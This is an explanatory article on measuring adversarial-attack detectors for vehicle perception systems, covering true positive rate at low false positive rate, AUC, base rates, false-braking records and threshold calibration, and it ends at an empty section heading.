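# Measuring adversarial attack detectors for vehicles: true positive rate at low false positive rate, and AUC

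## What does an attack detector do, and how can it be wrong?

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems depend on perception models, which are neural networks that take in camera images and other sensor readings and output the positions of cars and pedestrians, the course of the lane, or the distance to the vehicle in front. An attacker can manipulate the readings to make a model's output wrong. An attack detector is a separate program that labels each input as clean or attacked and raises an alarm when it finds an attack. (An object detector is a perception model that finds cars and pedestrians.) An attack detector can miss an attack or raise an alarm when there is no attack, and measuring one mostly means counting both kinds of error fairly.

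### How an attack reaches the vehicle

Most of these detectors look for adversarial perturbations. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines these as changes that alter a classifier's prediction while the input still looks much the same to a person. The attacker adds a pattern δ to an image x and keeps the size of δ below a limit ε, called the perturbation strength. The model the attacker wants to mislead is called the target model.

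Attackers often find δ with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how changing each pixel would affect the target model's error, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, trims the total change back to the limit, and repeats. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) ran forty such steps on 1,000 street images, with ε set to 16/255 of a pixel's full range. One object detector's mean average precision, an accuracy score out of 100, fell from 30.2 to 0.18.

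Random noise does far less damage than an optimised attack. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked the driving model of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system made by Comma.ai, by altering the pixels that show the vehicle ahead. When that vehicle was less than 20 metres away, the strongest optimised attack shifted the model's distance estimate by 34.45 metres on average, while random noise shifted it by 0.30 metres.

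The attacker still has to get the pattern into the vehicle. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, sort attacks by route:

- A digital attack changes the image data directly, after the camera has recorded it.
- A physical attack changes the scene, for instance with a printed patch on a stop sign.
- A physics-based attack interferes with the sensor itself. Sound waves can disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture, and electromagnetic signals can put coloured strips across it.

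Attackers can also target sensors other than cameras. *SoK*, a survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), covers lasers that plant false points in the readings of a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with light pulses), spoofed radar echoes and forged satellite-positioning signals. Zhang, Luo and colleagues are cautious about how well the attacks they cover work on a real road. Acoustic and electromagnetic attacks need close range and precise alignment, and researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 object-detection and localisation attacks listed in the survey against a system that combines several sensors. The attacked images in a detector's test set are also often simulated. For example, Sahu and colleagues applied blur and coloured strips to images from CARLA, a driving simulator.

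### Raising an alarm or resisting the attack

A designer can try to harden the target model so that it gives the right output despite the perturbation, or can leave the model unchanged and add a detector. Hardening usually means training the model on attacked images, called adversarial training, or cleaning up every image before the model receives it.

Hardening an object detector can make it less accurate on clean images. When Chen, Monteuuis and Petit hardened theirs with a published method named RobustDet, its score under attack rose from 0.18 to 6.2, but its score on clean images dropped from 30.2 to 19.8. Better tuning might recover some of that loss. Cleaning the images gave mixed results on OpenPilot. Under the strongest attack, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that random resizing and padding cut the error at close range from 34.45 metres to about 5. At 60 to 80 metres, the estimate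 was 21 metres off with the same treatment, whereas the attack alone had shifted it by 8.5 metres. Neither the model nor the cleaning step raises an alarm in such a case, so the vehicle keeps using the wrong estimate.

A detector leaves the target model's output on clean frames unchanged, but its alarm does not provide the pedestrian's correct position. Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, intend their detector to warn the planning system that the perception output is unreliable. Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe halt or a switch to a backup controller in response to an alarm, but leave building one to future work.

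### What a detector looks for

Many detectors compare a model's outputs with each other, because a perturbation aimed at one output tends to leave the others alone or damage them differently. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit compare object detection, which draws a box around each object, with instance segmentation, which marks each object's exact pixels. A box and a mask match if they overlap enough and carry the same label. Klingner and colleagues compare the edges in the image, the estimated depth map and the segmentation. These edges largely coincide in a clean image, and a perturbation misaligns them. Their detector checks all three pairings and raises an alarm if at least two fail.

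A detector can also compare images from different cameras. The vehicles that Sahu and colleagues simulate have three cameras with overlapping views, so a ghost car in the left image should also appear in the centre image where the two overlap. A detector can compare successive frames too, because at 20 frames per second a real scene changes little from one frame to the next, while an attack may appear abruptly. According to Zhang and colleagues, consistency checks work because many attackers cannot control the error precisely or sustain it over many frames. An attacker who can do both is harder to detect.

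Another approach is to train a classifier on examples of known attacks. In *RAID*, Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020) record the activity of neurons inside the target model for clean and attacked images, discard the neurons whose average activity hardly differs between the two, and train a simple classifier on a random selection of the rest. They tested this on handwritten digits and small photographs, not on driving. The AD² detector combines approaches. It compares cameras and successive frames, but it learned to recognize inconsistencies from 11,210 examples, 60% of which carried one of three attacks. Any trained classifier may miss an attack that was not among its examples.

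### From image to score to alarm

Whatever signal it uses, the attack detector reduces it to a number, the detection score. For example, the consistency score of Chen, Monteuuis and Petit is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of boxes that have a matching mask and the share of masks that have a matching box. This equals twice the number of matches divided by the total number of boxes and masks. Suppose the object detector draws 10 boxes, the segmentation model finds 8 masks, and 6 of them match. The score is 12/18, or 0.67. If an attack then fills the image with ghosts, so that there are 40 boxes, still 8 masks, and only 2 matches, the score falls to 4/48, or 0.08.

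The detector then compares the score with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is lower, because here a low score is suspicious. Other detectors treat a high score as suspicious, and subtracting a consistency score from 1 converts it to that form. Choosing the threshold means balancing false alarms against missed attacks. On the data of Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, a consistency threshold of 0.75 would set off alarms on clean images, and one of 0.2 would let attacks through.

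Once the threshold is in place, each input ends in one of four ways:

- A true positive (TP) is an attacked input that raises an alarm.
- A false negative (FN) is an attacked input that does not.
- A false positive (FP) is a clean input that raises an alarm.
- A true negative (TN) is a clean input that does not.

Three ratios follow from the counts. The true positive rate, TPR = TP/(TP + FN), is the share of attacked inputs that raise an alarm. The false positive rate, FPR = FP/(FP + TN), is the share of clean inputs that raise one. Precision, TP/(TP + FP), is the share of alarms that were raised by attacked inputs. TPR and FPR are each calculated from one group of inputs, but precision is calculated from both, so it changes with the proportion of attacked inputs in the test. Papers on vehicles also use "false positive" for a car that an object detector reports where there is none, but FP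 here counts only false alarms from the attack detector.

Researchers must also decide which inputs count as attacked. Eniser and colleagues discard every perturbed image that the target model still classifies correctly, so their figures cover only successful attacks. Sahu and colleagues feed their detector pairs of successive frames and label each pair by the later frame, so a pair with an attacked frame followed by a clean one counts as benign.

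### Ten clean images and ten attacked ones

Take a small test with invented scores, where higher means more suspicious.

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 |
| Attacked | 0.22, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |

The two groups overlap. One clean image scores 0.80, perhaps because reflections on a wet road confused one of the tasks, and one attack gets by with 0.22. No threshold separates the groups perfectly. Moving it down from the top gives these counts:

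| Alarm above | TP | FN | FP | TN | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.62 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| 0.55 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 70% | 20% | 78% |
| 0.37 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 0.21 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 100% | 60% | 63% |

Each row is a possible operating point, the setting at which the detector runs. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Because a false alarm can make a vehicle brake unnecessarily, its designers will care mostly about the upper rows.

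The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that no input raises an alarm, to the top right, where it is so low that every input does.

```
TPR
1.0 |                       o---------------o
0.9 |           o-----------o
0.8 |       o---o
0.7 |       o
0.6 |   o
0.5 |   |
0.4 |   |
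0.3 o---o
0.2 |
0.1 |
0.0 o---+---+---+---+---+---+---+---+---+---+
    0      0.2     0.4     0.6     0.8     1.0  FPR
```

Lowering the threshold past an attacked image's score moves the curve up by 0.1, and lowering it past a clean image's score moves the curve right by 0.1. One attacked image and one clean image both score 0.60, so at that threshold the curve moves diagonally from (0.1, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.7).

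The area under this curve is the AUC. It equals the fraction of pairs in which the attacked image scores higher when every attacked image is paired with every clean one, with a tie counting as half. Here there are 100 pairs. The attacked image at 0.22 outscores 4 clean images, the one at 0.40 outscores 7, and the one at 0.50 outscores 8. The one at 0.60 outscores 8 and ties with one, which gives 8.5. The images at 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 outscore 9 each, and the top three outscore all 10. The total is 4 + 7 + 8 + 8.5 + 27 + 30 = 84.5 out of 100, so the AUC is 0.845.

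Adding the areas under the plotted line from left to right gives the same result, 0.03 + 0.065 + 0.08 + 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.845. A detector that scored images at random would have an AUC near 0.5, and a perfect one would have an AUC of 1. The AUC covers all thresholds, including many that no vehicle would use.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure

Hendrycks and Gimpel decline to report accuracy, a simpler measure that gives the share of all inputs the detector labels correctly, because it depends on the threshold. The right threshold depends on how a user weighs missed attacks against false alarms. In the example, the same detector with the same scores has an accuracy of 65% at a threshold of 0.82 and 80% at a threshold of 0.37.

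Accuracy also depends on how many attacked images the tester happened to include. If a share p of the test set is attacked, then

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR).

With ten images of each kind, p is one half and the threshold of 0.37 scores higher. If the test set instead holds 990 clean images and 10 attacked ones, and each threshold keeps the same TPR and FPR, the threshold of 0.37 scores 70.2% and the threshold of 0.82 scores 99.3%. The ranking reverses even though the detector is the same. A program that never raises an alarm would score 99% on this test set.

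The AD² experiments include real cases of this. Of the 4,450 test inputs, 1,780 were clean, and the task was to label each input as benign or as one of three attacks. One of the older methods that Sahu and colleagues ran for comparison reached 40% accuracy. Its rates for each class show that it never labeled an input benign, so as an alarm it would have sounded on every frame. Labeling every input benign would also have given 40% accuracy. Another method, which measures image sharpness, reached 58.5%. It caught every blurred image, as expected, but it mislabeled all 890 images with ghost objects and labeled 59% of all attacked inputs benign.

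## Why must the false positive rate be so low in a vehicle?

A camera that records 20 frames per second produces 72,000 frames in an hour of driving, and nearly all of them are clean. Even a small FPR can therefore cause constant false alarms. A detector that checks every frame flags 3,600 clean frames an hour at an FPR of 5%, 720 at 1%, and 72 at 0.1%. To flag only one clean frame an hour, it needs an FPR of 1/72,000, or about 0.0014%.

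Klingner and colleagues report their detector's TPR at an FPR of 5%, reasoning that a common rate makes detectors easy to compare. That rate is sensible for comparison, but a vehicle that reacted to every flagged frame would react to a false alarm once a second on average.

More cameras make the requirement stricter. With three cameras and a separate detector for each, an hour yields 216,000 images, and keeping false flags to one an hour requires an FPR of about 0.0005%. A detector that judges all three images together, as AD² does, makes one decision per set of images, so adding cameras doesn't add decisions. False flags also add up across a fleet. If 1,000 vehicles each drive ten hours a day and flag one clean frame an hour, the operator receives 10,000 false flags a day.

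These figures count individual frames, but flagged frames tend to come in runs because whatever triggers a false flag usually keeps triggering it while it stays in view. A two-second reflection can cause 40 false flags. If all false flags came in runs of 40, an FPR of 1% would produce 18 separate alarms an hour, and 0.1% just under two.

False alarms can also cluster. In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, began investigating sudden braking in Tesla cars. According to Autoblog (2022), the agency noted that the braking could happen "often repeatedly during a single drive cycle". An average rate over many hours of driving can hide such clusters.

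### How many alarms would be real

The FPR also determines whether an alarm is worth believing. That depends on the base rate, the share of inputs in real use that carry an attack. Call it π. Out of N frames, πN carry an attack, and the detector flags TPR × πN of them. The remaining (1 − π)N are clean, and it flags FPR × (1 − π)N of those. Precision is the attacked share of everything it flags:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

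Bayes' rule converts the chance of an alarm given an attack into the chance of an attack given an alarm. If one frame in a million carries an attack and the TPR is 99%, the chance that an alarm is a real attack depends only on the FPR.

| FPR | Clean frames flagged per hour | Share of flagged frames that carry an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,600 | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 1% | 720 | about 1 in 10,000 |
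| 0.1% | 72 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0014% | 1 | about 1 in 15 |
| 0.0001% | 0.07 | about 1 in 2 |

A better TPR hardly helps. Raising it from 50% to 99% at an FPR of 1% improves precision only from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 10,000, and TPR cannot go much higher. Counting each run of flagged frames as one episode does not help either, unless false alarms last longer than attacks. If both last 40 frames, there are still about 10,000 false episodes for every real one.

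The attack rate of one in a million is an assumption, and is probably too high for an ordinary car. If each attack lasts two seconds, that rate means one attack in about 556 hours of driving, or one every 18 months for a car driven an hour a day. If attacks are rarer, precision is even lower.

Test sets contain far more attacks than real driving does. In the AD² test set, 60% of the inputs carried an attack, so a detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% would have a precision of 99.3%. Data from a real car can be just as unrepresentative. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) tested detectors that watch the Controller Area Network, the wiring over which a car's control units exchange messages. About 3.2% of the 1.55 million messages in its data were malicious. A detector with the same TPR and FPR would have a precision of about 77% on that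 data, and nobody could infer from either precision figure that 9,999 of 10,000 alarms might be false in use.

### Axelsson's argument and what followed

This problem arose in computer security long before it did in vehicles. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) deals with programs that search a computer network's logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its error rates while ignoring how rare the condition is. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, a person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

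Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to a break-in. A detector that catches all 20 needs an FPR of about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of them at the same FPR, 58% of its alarms are still real. At an FPR of 0.1%, about 2% of the alarms are real even if it catches all 20, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms any more.

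His argument depends on how people respond to alarms. He knew of no experiments with security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. He concluded that most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Even if there were few enough alarms to investigate every one, operators would still learn to ignore them if precision were low.

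Axelsson's base rate is 20 times higher than the one in a million assumed here for a vehicle, so the vehicle's problem is harder on these assumptions. A vehicle also has less time to respond, since at speed it may have to act within a second, whereas a security officer can investigate an alarm first. Axelsson saw no reason for the problem to ease, because faster computers produce more records while break-ins do not grow at the same pace. Similarly, more cameras and higher frame rates produce more images to check without a matching increase in attacks.

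Erbacher and colleagues (2022) later argued in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true ones. To deal with false alarms, an O'Reilly post for practitioners recommends more faithful logs and more finely tuned detection rules. For a vehicle, this would mean finding out which scenes cause false alarms, such as those with low sun or wet roads, and correcting for them. A single FPR doesn't show which scenes those are.

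An attacker may also want to cause false alarms. In Hossain and Moriano's study, the attacker may alter harmless messages so that the detector flags them, which disrupts the car and gradually reduces trust in the detector. The study's detectors mostly withstood these changes, but missed many more attacks when the attacker altered malicious messages. An earlier study cited by Hossain and Moriano reliably induced false alarms. An FPR measured on clean driving would not cover these alarms.

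### What a false alarm costs

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the vehicle responds. Logging the alarm has almost no effect on driving. But someone has to review the log for it to be useful, and at an FPR of 1% the fleet of 1,000 vehicles would add 7.2 million flagged frames to it every day.

The vehicle can also respond to an alarm by ignoring one sensor for a while. If it ignores the camera for a single frame and relies on radar, it loses very little. If it does so for 40 frames in a row, it drives without the camera for two seconds, and at 80 km/h it covers 44 metres in that time. If the radar is poor at recognising pedestrians, the false alarm has created a danger even though there was no attack.

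Drivers lose patience with a car that keeps handing them control. The UT Austin lecture *Intrusion Detection* warns that users disable or ignore a system that raises frequent false alarms. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that warns when a car is about to break a social rule of the road, such as making way for an ambulance. It also measures how often the monitor flags normal driving, in order to avoid "disruptive or distracting alerts". A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it has fewer ways to respond to an alarm.

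When a vehicle brakes, the driver behind may be too close to react in time, and a passenger may be standing or unbelted. A safe stop leaves the vehicle stationary on the road, possibly in a traffic lane, until someone decides that it can continue.

### The record of unnecessary braking

The best public evidence on needless braking comes from ordinary driver-assistance systems, which brake needlessly when their software detects an obstacle or a slowing car that is not there. Their record shows what happens in traffic when a car brakes needlessly and how much of this drivers and regulators tolerate, but it cannot show how often an attack detector would cause it.

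The Tesla investigation covered nearly 695,000 cars, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). It began with 354 complaints in nine months, and NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 reports when it ended on 29 June 2026. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour at highway speed, but stayed in their lane and did not stop. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) attributes the slowdowns to cruise-control and self-driving functions, not automatic emergency braking.

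Tesla changed its software in 2022, and the number of incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the case partly because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said that the closure did not rule out a defect. Complaints are a rough measure of false braking, because they rose after news of a Tesla recall in 2021 and many drivers who experience false braking never report it.

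Harder braking has been linked to more crashes and injuries. Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles* (2024) describes an investigation of automatic emergency braking in 2.99 million Hondas. NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be connected with the braking. Honda suggested that some owners had not understood how the system works. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* lists three crashes and eight injuries for two other Honda models, which together account for about 295,000 vehicles.

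Heavy trucks take longer to stop and are harder to avoid. NHTSA has been investigating false braking in Freightliner and Western Star trucks since 2023, and the investigation was still open in November 2026. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* (2026) reports that 24 complaints involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Some trucks came to a complete stop in their lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* (2026). Truck drivers blame ordinary triggers, such as the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend.

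A 2026 Hyundai recall gives an idea of how little false braking is acceptable. *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026) puts the recall at more than 421,000 vehicles. Hyundai had found 376 reports of false braking over 18 months, about one for every 1,100 vehicles. In four of them, another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, with four alleged injuries.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the FPR that a braking response would need. If each vehicle had driven 200 hours on average, and owners reported only one false braking in a hundred, there was one false braking about every 2,200 hours. If each lasted 40 frames at 20 frames per second, the FPR would be about 0.000025%, more than 50 times lower than the rate that gives one flagged frame an hour. The assumptions about driving time and reporting could each be off by several times. The manufacturer recalled the vehicles even at this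 level of false braking.

### The US test for false braking

US regulation includes a test for false braking but does not set a false positive rate. The test is part of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, a 2024 rule that requires automatic emergency braking in new light vehicles. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (2026) describes two scenarios, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. In the other, it drives between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart. Testers run each scenario with and without pressing the brake pedal. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) to what the driver's braking would produce.

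A system could pass both tests and still brake for no reason every day. The tests take place in daylight on dry, even pavement, with no rain, fog, low sun ahead, or overhead bridges or signs. They therefore leave out the overpass shadows that truck drivers complain about. Two scenes are too few to establish a false positive rate, so an attack detector connected to the brakes would need evidence from many hours of varied driving.

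The rule applies to most manufacturers from September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed a delay to September 2031. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* (2026) and other outlets reported the proposal as a final decision. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

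Carmakers want changes to the rule itself. In January 2025 their trade association asked a federal court to review it, and the court put the case on hold the following month (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). The association's president said that without substantial changes the rule would make cars brake unpredictably and erratically (Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, 2026). He represents companies that would have to pay for compliance, but making a system more sensitive does increase false braking. NHTSA has invited data on how practical the rule is, and SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* (2026) suggests that evidence of serious risks from unexpected braking could lead the agency to reconsider.

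### When a missed attack costs more

A missed attack may do far more harm than a needless stop. One attack shifted OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to the car ahead by 34 metres, and an error that large can cause a collision at full speed. False braking usually ends without contact. About 1% of the reports to Hyundai involved a crash, and the true share is probably lower, since people are more likely to report a crash than a scare. NHTSA accepts a similar trade-off by requiring automatic braking even though such systems sometimes brake for nothing. It estimated that the 2024 rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

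The expected-cost rule puts both errors on one scale. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm, and C_miss the loss that an alarm would have prevented. The expected cost per frame is

π × (1 − TPR) × C_miss + (1 − π) × FPR × C_false.

A vehicle without a detector has no false alarms and misses every attack, so its expected cost is π × C_miss. The detector is worth having if its own expected cost is lower, which is the case when

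TPR / FPR > ((1 − π) / π) × (C_false / C_miss).

The same comparison guides the choice of threshold. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the gain in TPR, divided by the rise in FPR, exceeds the right-hand side. That ratio is the slope of the ROC curve, so the best operating point is where the slope falls below the right-hand side.

This example uses invented numbers throughout. A detector has three possible settings, and the base rate is one in a million. A false alarm costs $10 on average, since most cause only a jolt and a short delay. The table gives the expected cost per million frames, or about 14 hours of driving, for two values of C_miss.

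| Setting | TPR | FPR | If a missed attack costs $100,000 | If a missed attack costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 0% | $100,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Sensitive | 99% | 1% | $101,000 | $200,000 |
| Middle | 80% | 0.01% | $21,000 | $2,001,000 |
| Strict | 50% | 0.001% | $50,100 | $5,000,100 |

At the lower cost per miss, the sensitive setting is slightly worse than having no detector, because it prevents $99,000 of damage from attacks but causes $100,000 of damage through false alarms. The middle setting is the best of the three, and the strict one misses too many attacks to justify the few dollars it saves. If a miss costs $10 million, the sensitive setting is easily the best, even though 9,999 of its 10,000 alarms are still false. Low precision alone therefore doesn't prove that a detector is useless.

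The result depends just as much on the base rate of attacks, which is much harder to estimate than the cost of a crash. If only one frame in a billion carries an attack and a miss still costs $10 million, the sensitive setting costs about ten times as much as having no detector, and the middle setting is again the best. An operator who believes attacks are this rare needs a very low FPR even if each attack could kill someone.

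The rule also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, which is too simple if a person is involved. A driver who has dismissed 20 false alarms may also dismiss the real one, and the 99% in the table then no longer describes what the detector achieves. Axelsson raised this concern, and it means the acceptable FPR is lower than the calculated value.

A response that does less harm in a false alarm allows a higher FPR, provided that it still prevents some damage in a real attack. Slowing down gently might do a tenth as much harm as hard braking and prevent half as much damage, and the rule would then allow an FPR five times as high for the same TPR. A log entry does even less harm, but it does not prevent the collision. A designer could therefore set one threshold for recording a frame, a higher one for slowing down and the highest for an emergency stop, each with its own TPR and FPR.

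## How is the true positive rate measured at a fixed false positive rate?

A designer can set the threshold for each of these responses from clean data alone, because the FPR depends only on how clean inputs score. Attacked inputs come in afterwards, to find out how many attacks the threshold catches. To measure the TPR at 1% FPR, a tester takes six steps:

1. Finish the detector, including any training and any rescaling of its scores.
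2. Score clean frames that played no part in building it.
3. Set the threshold so that 1% of these scores lie beyond it.
4. Freeze the threshold.
5. Score attacked frames. The share beyond the threshold is the TPR.
6. Score fresh clean frames. The share beyond the threshold is the FPR that the detector actually achieves, and it should be close to 1%.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact rule for step 3. The threshold is the kth lowest of the n clean scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the desired FPR. The detector flags any score above the threshold. With 999 clean frames and an FPR of 1%, k is 990, so nine of the scores lie above the threshold. A new clean frame that joins the 999 is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and ten of those places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%.

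With fewer than 99 clean frames, the same rule gives an infinite threshold, and the detector never raises an alarm. At 20 frames per second, an FPR of one flagged frame per hour requires at least 71,999 clean frames.

The rule assumes that new frames come from the same source as the calibration frames and that their order makes no difference. Video breaks this assumption because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a tester shuffles the frames of one drive and splits them at random, near-copies end up on both sides of the split, and step 6 then confirms a threshold that might fail on a different road. Holding out whole drives prevents this overlap.

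Yun and colleagues checked their own threshold on photographs, where the assumption is easier to meet. They used 5,000 clean images to set a threshold for an FPR of 5% and another 5,000 to test it. The detector flagged 279 of the second group, or 5.58%, and chance could explain the difference from 5%.

### When the clean frames change

Calibration fixes the FPR only for frames like the calibration frames. A different city, a wet winter or a new camera can shift the scores of clean frames, which changes the FPR at the frozen threshold. Yun and colleagues measured such shifts on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They set a threshold for an FPR of 5% on unaltered photographs, altered other clean photographs in five ways, and counted the false alarms. Then they set a new threshold for each kind of alteration.

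| Change to the clean images | FPR at the old threshold | FPR at a new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

A tester who skipped step 6 would have reported an FPR of 5% in every row. The changes in brightness and contrast were mild, while the noise and pixelation were severe, so the table cannot be used to rank the causes. It also cannot be used to predict the FPR of a real car in the rain. But cameras add noise when they amplify their signal at night, and water on the lens blurs the picture.

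Thresholds for lower FPRs may be more fragile. In another test, Yun and colleagues added strong random noise to clean images and kept those that the target model still classified as before. The noise raised the FPR from 5% to 17.5% at one threshold (3.5 times) and from 1% to 12.4% at a stricter one (about 12 times).

Recalibration requires clean frames from the new conditions. If it raises the threshold, the detector also catches fewer attacks, so the tester must remeasure the TPR. *A Few Large Shifts* shows a similar drop in a related analysis, although it compares each image with its clean original, which a detector in use does not have. A threshold set on mirrored images alone caught 98% of attacks but flagged about 23% of clean images that had noise or cropping instead. A threshold set on a mixture of mirrored, noisy and cropped images flagged 4% to 6% of each kind and caught 88% of attacks.

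Calibrating the threshold on a mixture of driving conditions fixes only the average FPR. Suppose 1% of the clean calibration frames are foggy, and the detector flags all of those and no others. Its overall FPR is 1%, but its FPR in fog is 100%. Testers can expose this by keeping one threshold and reporting the FPR separately for each type of weather, location and camera.

### An example from driving

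Klingner and colleagues give a detailed example from driving, a 2022 detector that predates Yun and colleagues'. It compares the edges in a camera image with those in the depth map and the segmentation that a single neural network produces from that image. In the image and the depth map, an edge is a large difference between neighbouring pixels. The segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road or car, and an edge is where neighbouring pixels belong to different classes.

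The detector compares the edges in each pair using structural similarity, which looks at small patches instead of single pixels. A check fails if the pair's similarity falls below that pair's threshold, and the detector raises the alarm if two of the three checks fail. To make attacks easier to detect, Klingner and colleagues also trained the network to produce edges that agree on clean images. Without this training, the average TPR in their main test dropped from 59% to 53%.

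The researchers fixed the false positive rate (FPR) at 5% because a high rate would cause too many false alarms in practice. They consider the true positive rate (TPR) at this FPR easier to interpret than AUC. They add that a reader can calculate the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, from the two rates. However, the calculation also requires the share of images that are attacked. A detector with a TPR of 42% and an FPR of 5% has an F1 score of 0.57 if half the images are attacked, and 0.13 if one in a hundred is.

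The main test used 200 street images from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In a single step, FGSM changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the target model's error. ε is the root-mean-square change to the pixel values, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the TPR at 5% FPR for FGSM, the stronger PGD attack and random noise. It also includes results on 500 images from Cityscapes, another street-scene dataset.

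| Images and perturbation | ε = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, FGSM | 6% | 11% | 42% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| KITTI, PGD | 6% | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% | 91% |
| KITTI, random noise | 6% | 12% | 49% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Cityscapes, FGSM | 9% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cityscapes, PGD | 10% | 37% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A TPR of 6% is close to chance. A program that flagged 5% of images at random would catch about 5% of the attacks, or two fewer in every 200.

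The detector's true positive rate averages 59% over the six strengths of FGSM on KITTI, but it is not near 59% at any of them. The detector misses nearly all the weak attacks and catches nearly all the strong ones. The average also depends on which strengths the testers chose, and would be 39% without the two strongest.

At an attack strength of ε = 4, the detector catches 42% of attacks. Klingner and colleagues' ROC curve for this strength reaches a TPR of about 90% only at an FPR of 20%. At 20 frames per second, that FPR means flagging four clean frames every second. At ε = 16, one threshold catches every attack without flagging any clean image, but 200 clean images are too few to establish an FPR as low as a vehicle needs.

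Klingner and colleagues found that weak PGD attacks, with ε of 4 or less, could mislead the network badly and still escape detection. The PGD figures in the table are for attacks on the segmentation. When the attack targeted the depth map instead, the TPR on KITTI at ε = 4 fell from 31% to 16%. Their conclusion that the detector reliably catches all perturbations from ε = 8 upwards is too generous, because at ε = 8 on KITTI it caught 71% of PGD attacks and only 12% of images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. They expect the detector to do worse on a perturbation that covers only part of the image, because it judges the image as a whole.

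The detector flagged the images in the random noise row about as often as it flagged FGSM attacks, although no attacker made them. Klingner and colleagues count this as successful detection, which is reasonable if the noise is strong enough to mislead the network. If a camera produced similar noise on a dark road and the network still made correct predictions, these detections would be false positives. A detector with a 5% FPR on clean daytime images could then have a 96% FPR at night.

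A test on fresh clean frames would help settle this, but none is reported here. The thresholds come from clean validation images, and the TPR appears to come from attacked versions of the same images. Klingner and colleagues made their design choices on KITTI and tested the finished design on Cityscapes, which is a fair test of the design. But they again assume an FPR of 5% on Cityscapes and do not report what FPR the KITTI thresholds would give there. The attacks in the table were also made without taking the detector into account; they tested attackers who know about the detector separately.

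### What a vote does to the false positive rate

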